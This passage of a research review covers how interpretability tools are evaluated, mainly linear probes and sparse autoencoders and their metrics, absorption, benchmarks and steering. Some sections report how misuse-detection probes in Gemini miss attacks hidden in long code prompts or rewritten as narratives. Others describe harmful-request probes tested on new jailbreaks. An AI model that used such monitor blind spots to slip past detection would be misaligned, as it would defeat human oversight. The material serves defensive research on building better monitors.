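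Elazar and colleagues found that a probe on BERT could find the start of a phrase 85% of the time, yet removing that information did not hurt BERT's word prediction. Across the six properties they studied, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal, although six is a small number. In these runs, BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the word was hidden, removing phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than removing random directions did, so BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries.

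Removing a property from a model's representations can also remove correlated properties, and it misses anything a linear probe cannot find. Barez and colleagues add that unchanged performance after removal does not prove the model didn't use the property, since the model may have another copy of it or another way to reach the answer.

Researchers often delete only the direction that a probe found, but this shortcut can leave redundant copies of the information intact. Suppose an activation stores a value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting that number leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) deleted probe directions in networks that tracked quantities such as the nesting depth of brackets, and a retrained probe recovered its original accuracy in every case. Deleting directions until no linear probe beat chance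 reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by under 3%. Probes also did best several layers later than the layer where deletion did the most damage.

### Probes as detectors

A monitor that flags dangerous requests can work without any evidence that the model uses the information the monitor detects. But it needs to work on inputs unlike its training data, and accuracy on similar held-out examples does not test that. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

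Their simplest probe, a linear one, scored every token and averaged the scores. It missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of those placed in very long prompts full of computer code. Averaging probably explains most of the difference. If 100 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and 900,000 tokens of code score −1 each, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for the code alone.

Gemini's activations still contained the signal. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 87.88% of the long attacks after training on short prompts, but only 1.34% after training on long ones. Long prompts made training 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues designed probes that use the highest score from any short window of text. The one they selected missed 3.03% of long attacks after training without long prompts.

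Using the maximum score in a text can raise false alarms, because a long text has more places where a score might be high by chance. One linear probe that used the highest running average missed 1.73% of long attacks but flagged 13.55% of harmless long prompts. The selected probe flagged 1.23% of those harmless prompts but missed 42.46% of attacks that another model had rewritten as narratives. These results informed the misuse probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini, and they are a good reason to report errors separately for each kind of input.

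### What a careful probe result now reports

Barez and colleagues ask for control-task results, the simplest adequate probe, scores for every layer, a causal test, and a clear distinction between what a model encodes and what it uses. They also ask for checks across random seeds and data splits. In Voita and Titov's experiments, changing only the seed changed which of ELMo's two LSTM layers had the higher tagging accuracy.

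A study should also explain how its control works, because some recent controls could hardly have scored well. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) drew a new random label for every token, which no probe could predict on held-out data. Across one layer, selectivity rose by 26.70 points and raw accuracy by 26.71, so the control made almost no difference. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* used controls for word pairs and triples that did worse than guessing the average, because none of the test combinations had appeared in training. Subtracting those negative scores made selectivity higher than the score on the real task.

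The opposite happened with the length of grammatical dependencies. Selectivity was negative throughout training because word identity was easier to decode than the true label, but it rose steadily, so the models were probably learning something about dependency length. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits control tasks from its study of character counting, on the grounds that its probes had no fixed link between words and labels to memorise. That is reasonable, though a comparison with an untrained network would have been a useful check.

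*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* combines a suitable control with an intervention. The researchers saved activations from a model's written reasoning and copied each into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They labelled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" otherwise. Linear probes distinguished the two with an average AUROC of 0.836 for the Llama model and 0.796 for the Qwen model, well above what an activation's position in the reasoning could explain.

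They then built a direction for each question from its average recovering and failed activations, and rotated the model's activation towards it just before a direct answer. Accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. This shows that the directions can change an answer, but it doesn't show that the model normally uses them, and building them required knowing the correct answers. A direction averaged over a whole task gave no improvement. The probe scores were also a poor guide to where the intervention would work. On questions about causal judgement, the Qwen probe's AUROC was 0.524, close to chance, but the question-specific directions raised accuracy to 86%.

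## Reconstruction error and sparsity in sparse autoencoders

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are used to find a model's concepts without labels. This makes their results harder to check, because nobody has a list of the right concepts to compare them with. Researchers therefore judged SAEs mostly by how accurately they reconstruct the model's activations and how few latents they use to do so, since both can be measured without such a list.

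### How a sparse autoencoder works

SAEs are based on superposition, the hypothesis that a layer stores more concepts (usually called features) than it has dimensions. In the version given in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), only a few features are active on any one input.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is active, the activation is (1, 0), and its scores along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the active feature has a positive score. If all three are equally active, they cancel to (0, 0), which looks the same as none being active. Superposition therefore only works when few features are active at once, which is why SAEs are trained to find sparse solutions.

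An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into one number per latent, and a decoder, which adds up the latents' directions in proportion to those numbers:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so many latents stay inactive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent, and the full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Dictionaries can be very large; *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

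Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the latents' activations, and λ sets its weight. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but that number changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot lower it directly.

The L1 penalty also makes activations too small, an effect known as shrinkage. Suppose a latent should have an activation of 1, and λ is 1. Training then minimises (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = 0.5, so the SAE reconstructs only half of the feature. Several designs try to avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest latents. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Rajamanoharan and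 colleagues' Gated SAE computes separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and penalises only the first computation.

### L0, explained variance and loss recovered

L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. Explained variance compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation x̄:

explained variance = 1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

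It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than the average.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model. Researchers replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions, let the model continue from there, and record its cross-entropy loss. They also record the loss when they set the activations to zero:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

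Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 originally, 10.0 with the whole residual stream set to zero, and 3.35 with the SAE. Loss recovered is 1 − 0.35/7, or 95%, even though a rise of 0.35 means that the model's typical probability for the right token has fallen by about 30%. The percentage is high because setting the residual stream to zero ruins the model's predictions. Even a poor SAE with a loss of 4.4 would score 80%.

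Gao and colleagues objected to this metric and proposed measuring how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE inserted. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual formula, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### Ranking designs by a curve

Increasing λ makes an SAE sparser but less accurate, so each design produces a curve of possible results. The April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, gives these results for the residual stream of a small four-layer model:

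| λ | L0 | Normalised squared error | Loss recovered |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 81.6 | 0.095 | 95.7% |
| 5 | 33.2 | 0.163 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 8.7 | 0.255 | 83.9% |

In 2023 and 2024, papers commonly treated an SAE design as better if it reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues recommended the Gated SAE largely because it needed about half as many active latents for a comparable loss recovered. The argument for this practice was plausible. An SAE limited to a few latents per input should reconstruct much less accurately if its directions differ from the model's own, so good reconstruction at a low L0 should mean that the directions are right. These metrics also took little compute to measure for any model.

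Researchers at the time knew that the curve was only a proxy. Anthropic's April note says the team had no gold standard but found the training loss "a useful proxy", and warns that it was imperfectly linked to how useful the latents were and that the link might break down at scale. Gao and colleagues pointed out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation, but it would be a lookup table with no structure. Reconstruction also becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of dimensions. They therefore also tested whether individual latents matched known concepts and whether simple explanations could predict when latents were active.

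The February 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes replacing the L1 penalty with one based on tanh, which levels off for strongly active latents and so should cause less shrinkage. The new SAEs had better combinations of L0 and loss recovered, "often by a wide margin", but their latents were much harder to interpret. Many more latents were active very often, some on over 10% of inputs. The team could not fix this and set the idea aside.

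The Gated SAE's better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity did no such harm, but it did not clearly improve interpretability either. In a small double-blind study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found its latents about as interpretable as the older design's and could not establish whether either design was better.

### How a wrong dictionary can score better

A small example shows why a better curve need not mean better latents. Suppose a model has two features, A and B, whose directions are orthogonal unit vectors. Half of the inputs contain only A, and the other half contain both, so their activation is A + B. The SAE has two latents and no bias terms, and it may use only one latent per input.

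| Dictionary | Squared error on A | Squared error on A + B | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A and B (correct) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A and A + B (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one latent can be active, the correct dictionary has to leave out one feature on half of the inputs, while the wrong one reconstructs everything. If two latents can be active, both dictionaries reconstruct everything, but the correct one uses 1.5 latents on average and the wrong one uses only 1. The wrong dictionary therefore has the better tradeoff between reconstruction error and sparsity in both cases, even though anyone who read its first latent as "A is present" would be wrong about half of the inputs.

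### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found this pattern in language models and named it feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It arises when features form a hierarchy, where a specific feature (the child) occurs only when a general one (the parent) does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE can activate one fewer latent on that word by adding the "starts with S" direction to its latent for "short" and leaving the general latent inactive.

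They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The child latent's direction becomes B + δA, and the encoder reduces the parent latent's activation by δ whenever B is present. On an input with both features, the parent latent then has an activation of 1 − δ and the child latent an activation of 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)A + (B + δA) = A + B

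The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but the L1 penalty on this input falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The loss is therefore lowest when absorption is complete.

In the proof, the child latent's direction can grow longer, which by itself reduces the penalty. Many SAEs fix every direction at length one, so the child latent needs an activation of about 1.41 to rebuild A + B. Full absorption is the wrong solution, but it still lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41, a smaller saving than in the proof.

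To check that training finds this solution, Chanin and colleagues created data from four features in 50 dimensions and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. They then made one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only with another that was present in 25%. The SAE's latent for the more common feature now switched off whenever the rarer one was present. The SAE still recovered the two independent features perfectly.

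Researchers searched sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, for latents that detect a word's first letter. One SAE had a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead. This latent was only about a fifth as aligned as the main latent with the direction that a linear probe had found for "starts with S", but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Setting it to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the letter S. After the researchers removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, setting it to zero had no significant effect, so the model had been relying on the "starts with S" component that this latent had absorbed.

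Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in SAEs with more latents or a lower L0. More latents generally improve reconstruction and a lower L0 means greater sparsity, so the changes that researchers regarded as progress on the reconstruction-sparsity curve also tended to increase absorption. The measured rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases where a single latent takes over and the general latent is completely inactive.

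Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, uses "absorption" for a related effect, in which one latent replaces a family of features, such as apple, banana and pear. If k members of the family are active, representing each separately takes k latents. A single family latent uses k − 1 fewer but loses the differences between members, giving a squared error of α²k, where α is the size of each difference. With a penalty of λ per active latent, the single latent has a lower total loss once λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). For two active members with α = 0.5, the threshold is λ = 0.5. Zhang found the predicted ordering across families of related words in SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, with partial correlations of −0.605 and −0.914 in two layers on families held out until the end of the analysis. These are correlations in one small model, so they support the formula but don't establish that the penalty caused the merging.

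### Setting L0 too low

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that a wrong dictionary can score better than the correct one even without a feature hierarchy. Correlations between features are enough if the SAE may use fewer latents than there are active features. In the smallest experiment, an average of two out of five features were active on each input, and one feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the five features exactly. Another SAE started from the correct dictionary but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary by adding some of the feature that occurred with the others to each of the other four latents. When the correlations were negative, training subtracted some of that feature instead.

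One experiment used 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, to compare trained SAEs with a correct one built by hand from the true feature directions. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct SAE. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct one, though their latents bore little resemblance to the true features. Researchers who chose between these SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity would discard the correct one.

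Training recovered the correct dictionary at an L0 of 11, so the reconstruction objective does not always lead to a wrong answer. Setting L0 too high also mixed features together but left many latents correct, whereas setting it too low damaged all of them. Nobody knows the right L0 for a real language model, and reconstruction error can't be used to find it because the error keeps falling as L0 rises. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how strongly the decoder's directions overlap with arbitrary activations instead. In two language models, this measure indicated an L0 of about 200, while many publicly available SAEs use less than 100. The measure is also a proxy metric, and in one of the models its lowest value fell in a long, nearly flat stretch, so 200 is a rough estimate.

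These experiments also give some reason to reconsider the tanh penalty that Anthropic had set aside. A good curve had been poor evidence for the early tanh SAEs, but the penalty proved useful in a different design. A later recipe in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread combines a tanh penalty with JumpReLU. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs this way on the data with 50 features, many penalty strengths led to an L0 close to the correct 11.

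### A test with 3,200 known features

Real SAEs usually have many more latents than the activations have dimensions, which makes the task harder than in these small examples. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this with 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each synthetic activation was a sum of about 20 features with varying strengths. They trained four designs (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) and gave each the correct number of latents (3,200) and the correct L0 (20).

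They measured recovery by finding the latent closest to each true feature and calculating the cosine similarity between the two directions, which is 1 if the directions are identical. All features were equally common in the simpler setting, but in the other some were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| Setting | Design | Explained variance | True features recovered |
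|---|---|---:|---:|
| Equally common | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 67% | almost none |
| Equally common | TopK | not compared here | 99.9% |
| Unequal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 71% | 7–9% |
| Unequal | TopK | 71% | 43% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK explained about two-thirds of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When some features were more common than others, all four designs explained the same share of the variance, but TopK recovered about five times as many features as the others. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions.

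Recovery rates were low in the unequal setting partly because most features were rare. The SAEs recovered almost only the most common features. In this setting, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%, so a recovery rate of 43% is less of a failure than it sounds. Explained variance weights features by how often they occur, so an SAE can ignore thousands of rare features and still score almost as well. This matters for safety research, where the concept of interest may be rare. The setting with equal frequencies is stronger evidence against explained variance, because rarity cannot explain the result there.

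Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their features occur independently, unlike those in real networks, and argue that more realistic data would only be harder. But their data are also unusually crowded, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions overlap a great deal. TopK solved the equal-frequency problem almost perfectly, but its advantage did not carry over to activations from a real model, where partly random versions came close to the fully trained one.

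### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes hierarchy and correlation as well as superposition. Its standard version has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active on each input. About two-thirds of the features belong to trees, such as animal, dog and poodle, in which a child feature can occur only with its parent. The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Training one takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU, so the benchmark is also convenient for automated search.

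The benchmark measures recovery in two ways. One pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarities. The other treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and calculates an F1 score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs, and the one with the best reconstruction scored lower on recovery than the one with the worst.

Matryoshka SAEs had poor explained variance but the best recovery, with an F1 score of up to about 0.88. They are trained to reconstruct the activation from the first few latents alone, from a larger group, and so on up to the full set. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. It presumably also discourages absorption, since an early "animal" latent that fails to fire on poodles makes the reconstruction worse when the later "poodle" latent is excluded.

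Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best explained variance but poor recovery. They pick the latent that best aligns with the activation, subtract its contribution, and repeat on what remains until they reach the allowed number of latents, so they need no separate encoder. To find out why this reconstructs so well, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping L0 at 25. Fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. More overlap lowered explained variance for the other designs, as one would expect of a harder problem, but for Matching Pursuit it raised explained variance while both recovery scores fell. Because of accidental overlaps between features, the step-by-step search apparently chooses latents that happen to fit what remains even when the corresponding features are absent.

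Better encoders may therefore need more careful evaluation than simple ones. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that a more expressive encoder greatly improves reconstruction, but avoids claiming that its SAEs recover the true process behind the data.

Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on SynthSAEBench and got different results. The table shows explained variance and the average cosine similarity between true and learned features.

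| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

At an L0 of 20, explained variance ranks the four designs in the same order as recovery does, and at 100 it only swaps two that are nearly tied. It was a reasonable guide to which of these SAEs was better, but a poor guide to how good any of them was. BatchTopK, for example, explained 89% of the variance with an average similarity below 0.5. Matryoshka came last here but had the best recovery in the benchmark's own paper. The two papers used different training settings and recovery scores, so it is unclear why they disagree, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat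 either ranking as settled.

The conference abstract of *SynthSAEBench* describes the benchmark as a "controlled lower-bound test", on the grounds that a design that fails when every feature really is a direction is very unlikely to work on a language model. This argument is persuasive for failures that persist across many settings, but weaker for small differences between designs because, as *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges, nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. Linear probes trained on the same activations with the true labels reached an average F1 score of 0.974, and no SAE matched them, even under these favourable conditions. The features were therefore readable from the activations, and the SAEs' lower scores came from how they were designed and trained.

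## Whether better reconstruction made sparse autoencoders more useful

Researchers don't know a real language model's true features, so they cannot score SAEs on it the way SynthSAEBench does. Several teams instead gave SAEs tasks that people might want done anyway and checked whether the SAEs outperformed simpler tools. This standard is usually called downstream usefulness.

In work reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs will one day help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible.

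### Adding SAE probes to a pool of baselines

Probing was an obvious way to test whether sparse autoencoders are useful. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe that reads a few of them should need less data than one that reads thousands of raw activation values. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a named athlete plays basketball.

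For each task, they ran the language model Gemma-2-9B on the texts and passed the activation at each text's last token through an SAE. They picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a linear probe on those alone. The five baselines, which used the raw activations instead, were a linear probe, a regression on the activations' main directions of variation, a nearest-neighbour method, boosted decision trees and a multilayer probe.

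When many probes are compared, the one with the best test score may have won partly by luck, so its score tends to be too high. Suppose two probes each have a true AUROC of 0.80, and the test adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. Reporting the higher of the two test scores gives 0.811 on average, which is 0.011 too high. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose probes as a practitioner who cannot see the test data would. They chose the best baseline on separate validation data and recorded its test score, then added the SAE probes to the pool and repeated the process. The change in test score measured how much access to SAEs helped.

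With plenty of balanced data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The researchers had expected this, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations. They thought SAE probes would help when good data were scarce, so they cut the training sets to as few as two examples and separately varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%. Adding SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement at any setting, even though the procedure chose them for as many as 40 datasets.

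The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This corrupted the validation labels too, so they compared one SAE probe with the linear baseline and again found no advantage. On eight tasks where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the SAE probes often did worse. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99, but this fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the sentences into French. The latent did not respond to the French phrase at all, so it represented something narrower than the concept of a living room.

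The study also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Over that period, newer designs reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0. Probes on the newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant. If better reconstruction helped with this task, the effect was too small to distinguish from the variation among SAEs.

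### How the earlier positive findings weakened

Kantamneni and Engels, the two lead authors, had published more favourable results a few months earlier. In a post about the final paper, they write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing when they looked for a stronger baseline, although they had wanted SAEs to win. For example, SAEs at first seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but the researchers had picked the best method by its test score. When they used validation data instead, they could no longer tell in advance which method would do better.

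A stronger baseline also reduced the apparent advantage of SAE probes that read a whole text. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baselines still read only the last token. The share fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues added an attention probe, which reads the whole text, to the baselines.

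SAEs also seemed unusually good at revealing faults in datasets. In one dataset, a latent separated human-written from AI-written texts with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers later found that an ordinary linear probe could have revealed this without an SAE, if they had run it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looked at what it responded to most strongly.

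SAEs partly kept one advantage, which was helping researchers find faults in datasets. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a vote among three language models differed from about 25% of the labels. A single SAE latent was better than the linear probe at classifying these apparently mislabelled sentences, perhaps because the probe had learned from the wrong labels. Kantamneni and Engels still consider this kind of exploration the best case for SAEs. It was much easier with existing SAE tools, and they doubt that their linear-probe method would find a fault that was only the second or third most important pattern in the data.

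### Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety work. They trained probes on the activations of a chat version of Gemma-2-9B to detect harmful requests. Some of the harmful training prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to get round a model's refusals. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, including new jailbreaks and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as one for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question. The team expected an ordinary linear probe to rely partly on accidental features of the training prompts, and a probe on a few latents to use only the most important concepts.

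The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on about 20 SAE latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions. These probes scored only 0.0018 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. So a reconstruction can seem to preserve everything a task needs but lack information that matters when the inputs change.

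The baseline scored 0.999, so the SAEs had almost no room to beat it. The SAEs had also helped improve the linear probe they were compared with. Using a latent that responded to question marks, the researchers noticed that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they removed such differences before the final comparison. Otherwise, the probe might have learned to detect question marks. Smith and colleagues could not say why the SAEs lost. The SAEs may have failed to learn the right concepts, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE might lose.

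The team nevertheless gave basic SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues write that their own probing results would not have justified the decision alone, but that other groups had found similar weaknesses in probing, steering and unlearning. They kept using SAEs to investigate datasets and puzzling model behaviour. They advised anyone continuing the research to put less effort into the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, and more into known faults such as feature absorption.

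### SAEBench

In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with one another, since comparing them with linear probes cannot show which SAE is best. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on two language models and scored them on eight evaluations.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when reconstructions replace its activations |
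| Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts, from a description of a latent, which texts activate it |
| Sparse probing | How well one or a few latents detect a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | How much specific latents take over the work of a general one |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology and spares other knowledge |
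| RAVEL | Whether changing latents alters one fact about a thing and leaves its other facts alone |
| Spurious correlation removal | Whether deleting latents for an irrelevant trait corrects a biased classifier |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether deleting one category's latents harms only the probe for that category |

Spurious correlation removal shows how such an evaluation works. Researchers train a classifier on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women, so it confuses gender with profession. They then set the latents most closely related to gender to zero and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

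(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained only on profession − accuracy before)

If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 75%, and a classifier trained only on profession reaches 90%, the score is 0.5. An SAE scores well only if it represents gender and profession in separate latents.

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs ranked first of the seven designs on loss recovered, Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth, and the original ReLU design ranked last. But for L0 between about 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best or close to best on five of the eight evaluations, including absorption, RAVEL and spurious correlation removal. This fits their high recovery scores in SynthSAEBench.

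As in the earlier work on absorption, larger dictionaries generally improved reconstruction but increased absorption. For most designs, going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents also made spurious correlations harder to remove. With Matryoshka SAEs, however, absorption increased only slightly and spurious correlations generally became easier to remove.

Reconstruction was of some use as a guide, because the ReLU design was also the worst on absorption, RAVEL and the two evaluations that delete latents. It was less helpful for choosing among the newer designs. In a March 2025 update, Karvonen and colleagues say the designs aimed mainly at better reconstruction were "often difficult to differentiate" on the benchmark. A high score also does not make an SAE worth using, because the benchmark mostly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat all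 the SAEs on several of its tasks.

### Steering with latents

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a latent's direction to its activations as it writes, so that the text mentions a chosen concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other steering methods in two Gemma models. For each layer studied, it used 500 concepts taken from the published labels of SAE latents. A language model gave each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 1, 2 and 2 gave 1.5, and a single 0 gave 0. *AxBench* also tested how well the methods detected the same concepts in texts.

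| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting the model | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

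SAEs did poorly at both concept detection and steering, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that bad automatic labels partly explain the detection results. When they used labelled examples to choose the latent, detection AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable latent often existed under another description. Counting words did about as well, which suggests that many of the test texts were easy to classify. Better detection did not improve steering. The linear probe detected concepts very well but steered worse than the SAE.

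*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offered a partial rebuttal by relabeling the latents of Gemma-2-9B with posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. It matched each latent to the user-assigned tag, such as "baseball", that best fit how often the latent was active in each post. It kept up to 50 of the best matches per website and tuned the steering strength for each. On several of the websites, these latents scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench, but still below prompting.

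That comparison is less favourable to SAEs than it sounds, because the LoRA score came from AxBench's own concepts. Prompting also did better on the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. The score for including the concept is stronger evidence. On that score, the selected latents did nearly as well as prompting, whereas randomly chosen latents with their published labels had been far behind. Some SAE latents therefore do cause the model to write about what their labels describe. Steering worked about equally well with sparser and less sparse SAEs, so a low L0 was not a useful predictor of steering performance either.

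### Finding concepts nobody has named

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) defends SAEs by distinguishing tasks that start with a known concept from tasks that aim to discover one. In detection, steering and unlearning, someone names the concept beforehand, so it is unsurprising that methods built around that concept do better than SAEs. But a researcher who wants to discover what makes people click on a headline can't use a linear probe for "surprise" without first thinking of surprise as a possible reason.

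Their main example is a method by Movva and others. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selects latents that predict an outcome such as clicks, and has a language model describe them. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older text-analysis methods, and human raters found them more helpful. This is a success for SAEs by the standard of beating a simple alternative, although the evidence comes from the method's developers.

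In their other main example, researchers used a close relative of SAEs to study a language model's own activations as it wrote a rhyming couplet. As soon as the model had finished the first line, which ended in "grab it", a latent for "rabbit" was active, and the second line ended in "rabbit". Experiments that changed the activations confirmed that the model had planned the rhyme.

Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. Once a latent has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A latent for "starts with S" that misses the word "short" is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to the right concept. However, this testing only removes false leads. It can't reveal concepts for which the SAE has no latent, and the experiments with known features suggest that rare concepts are the most likely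 to be missing.

Peng and colleagues drew their distinction after most of the results were available, and it is not a strict rule. They mention some recent successes with known concepts, and Kantamneni and colleagues used a linear probe to match several discoveries about datasets made with the SAE. Critics can also accept the distinction but argue that the most important problems, such as controlling a model's behaviour, involve concepts that people can already name.

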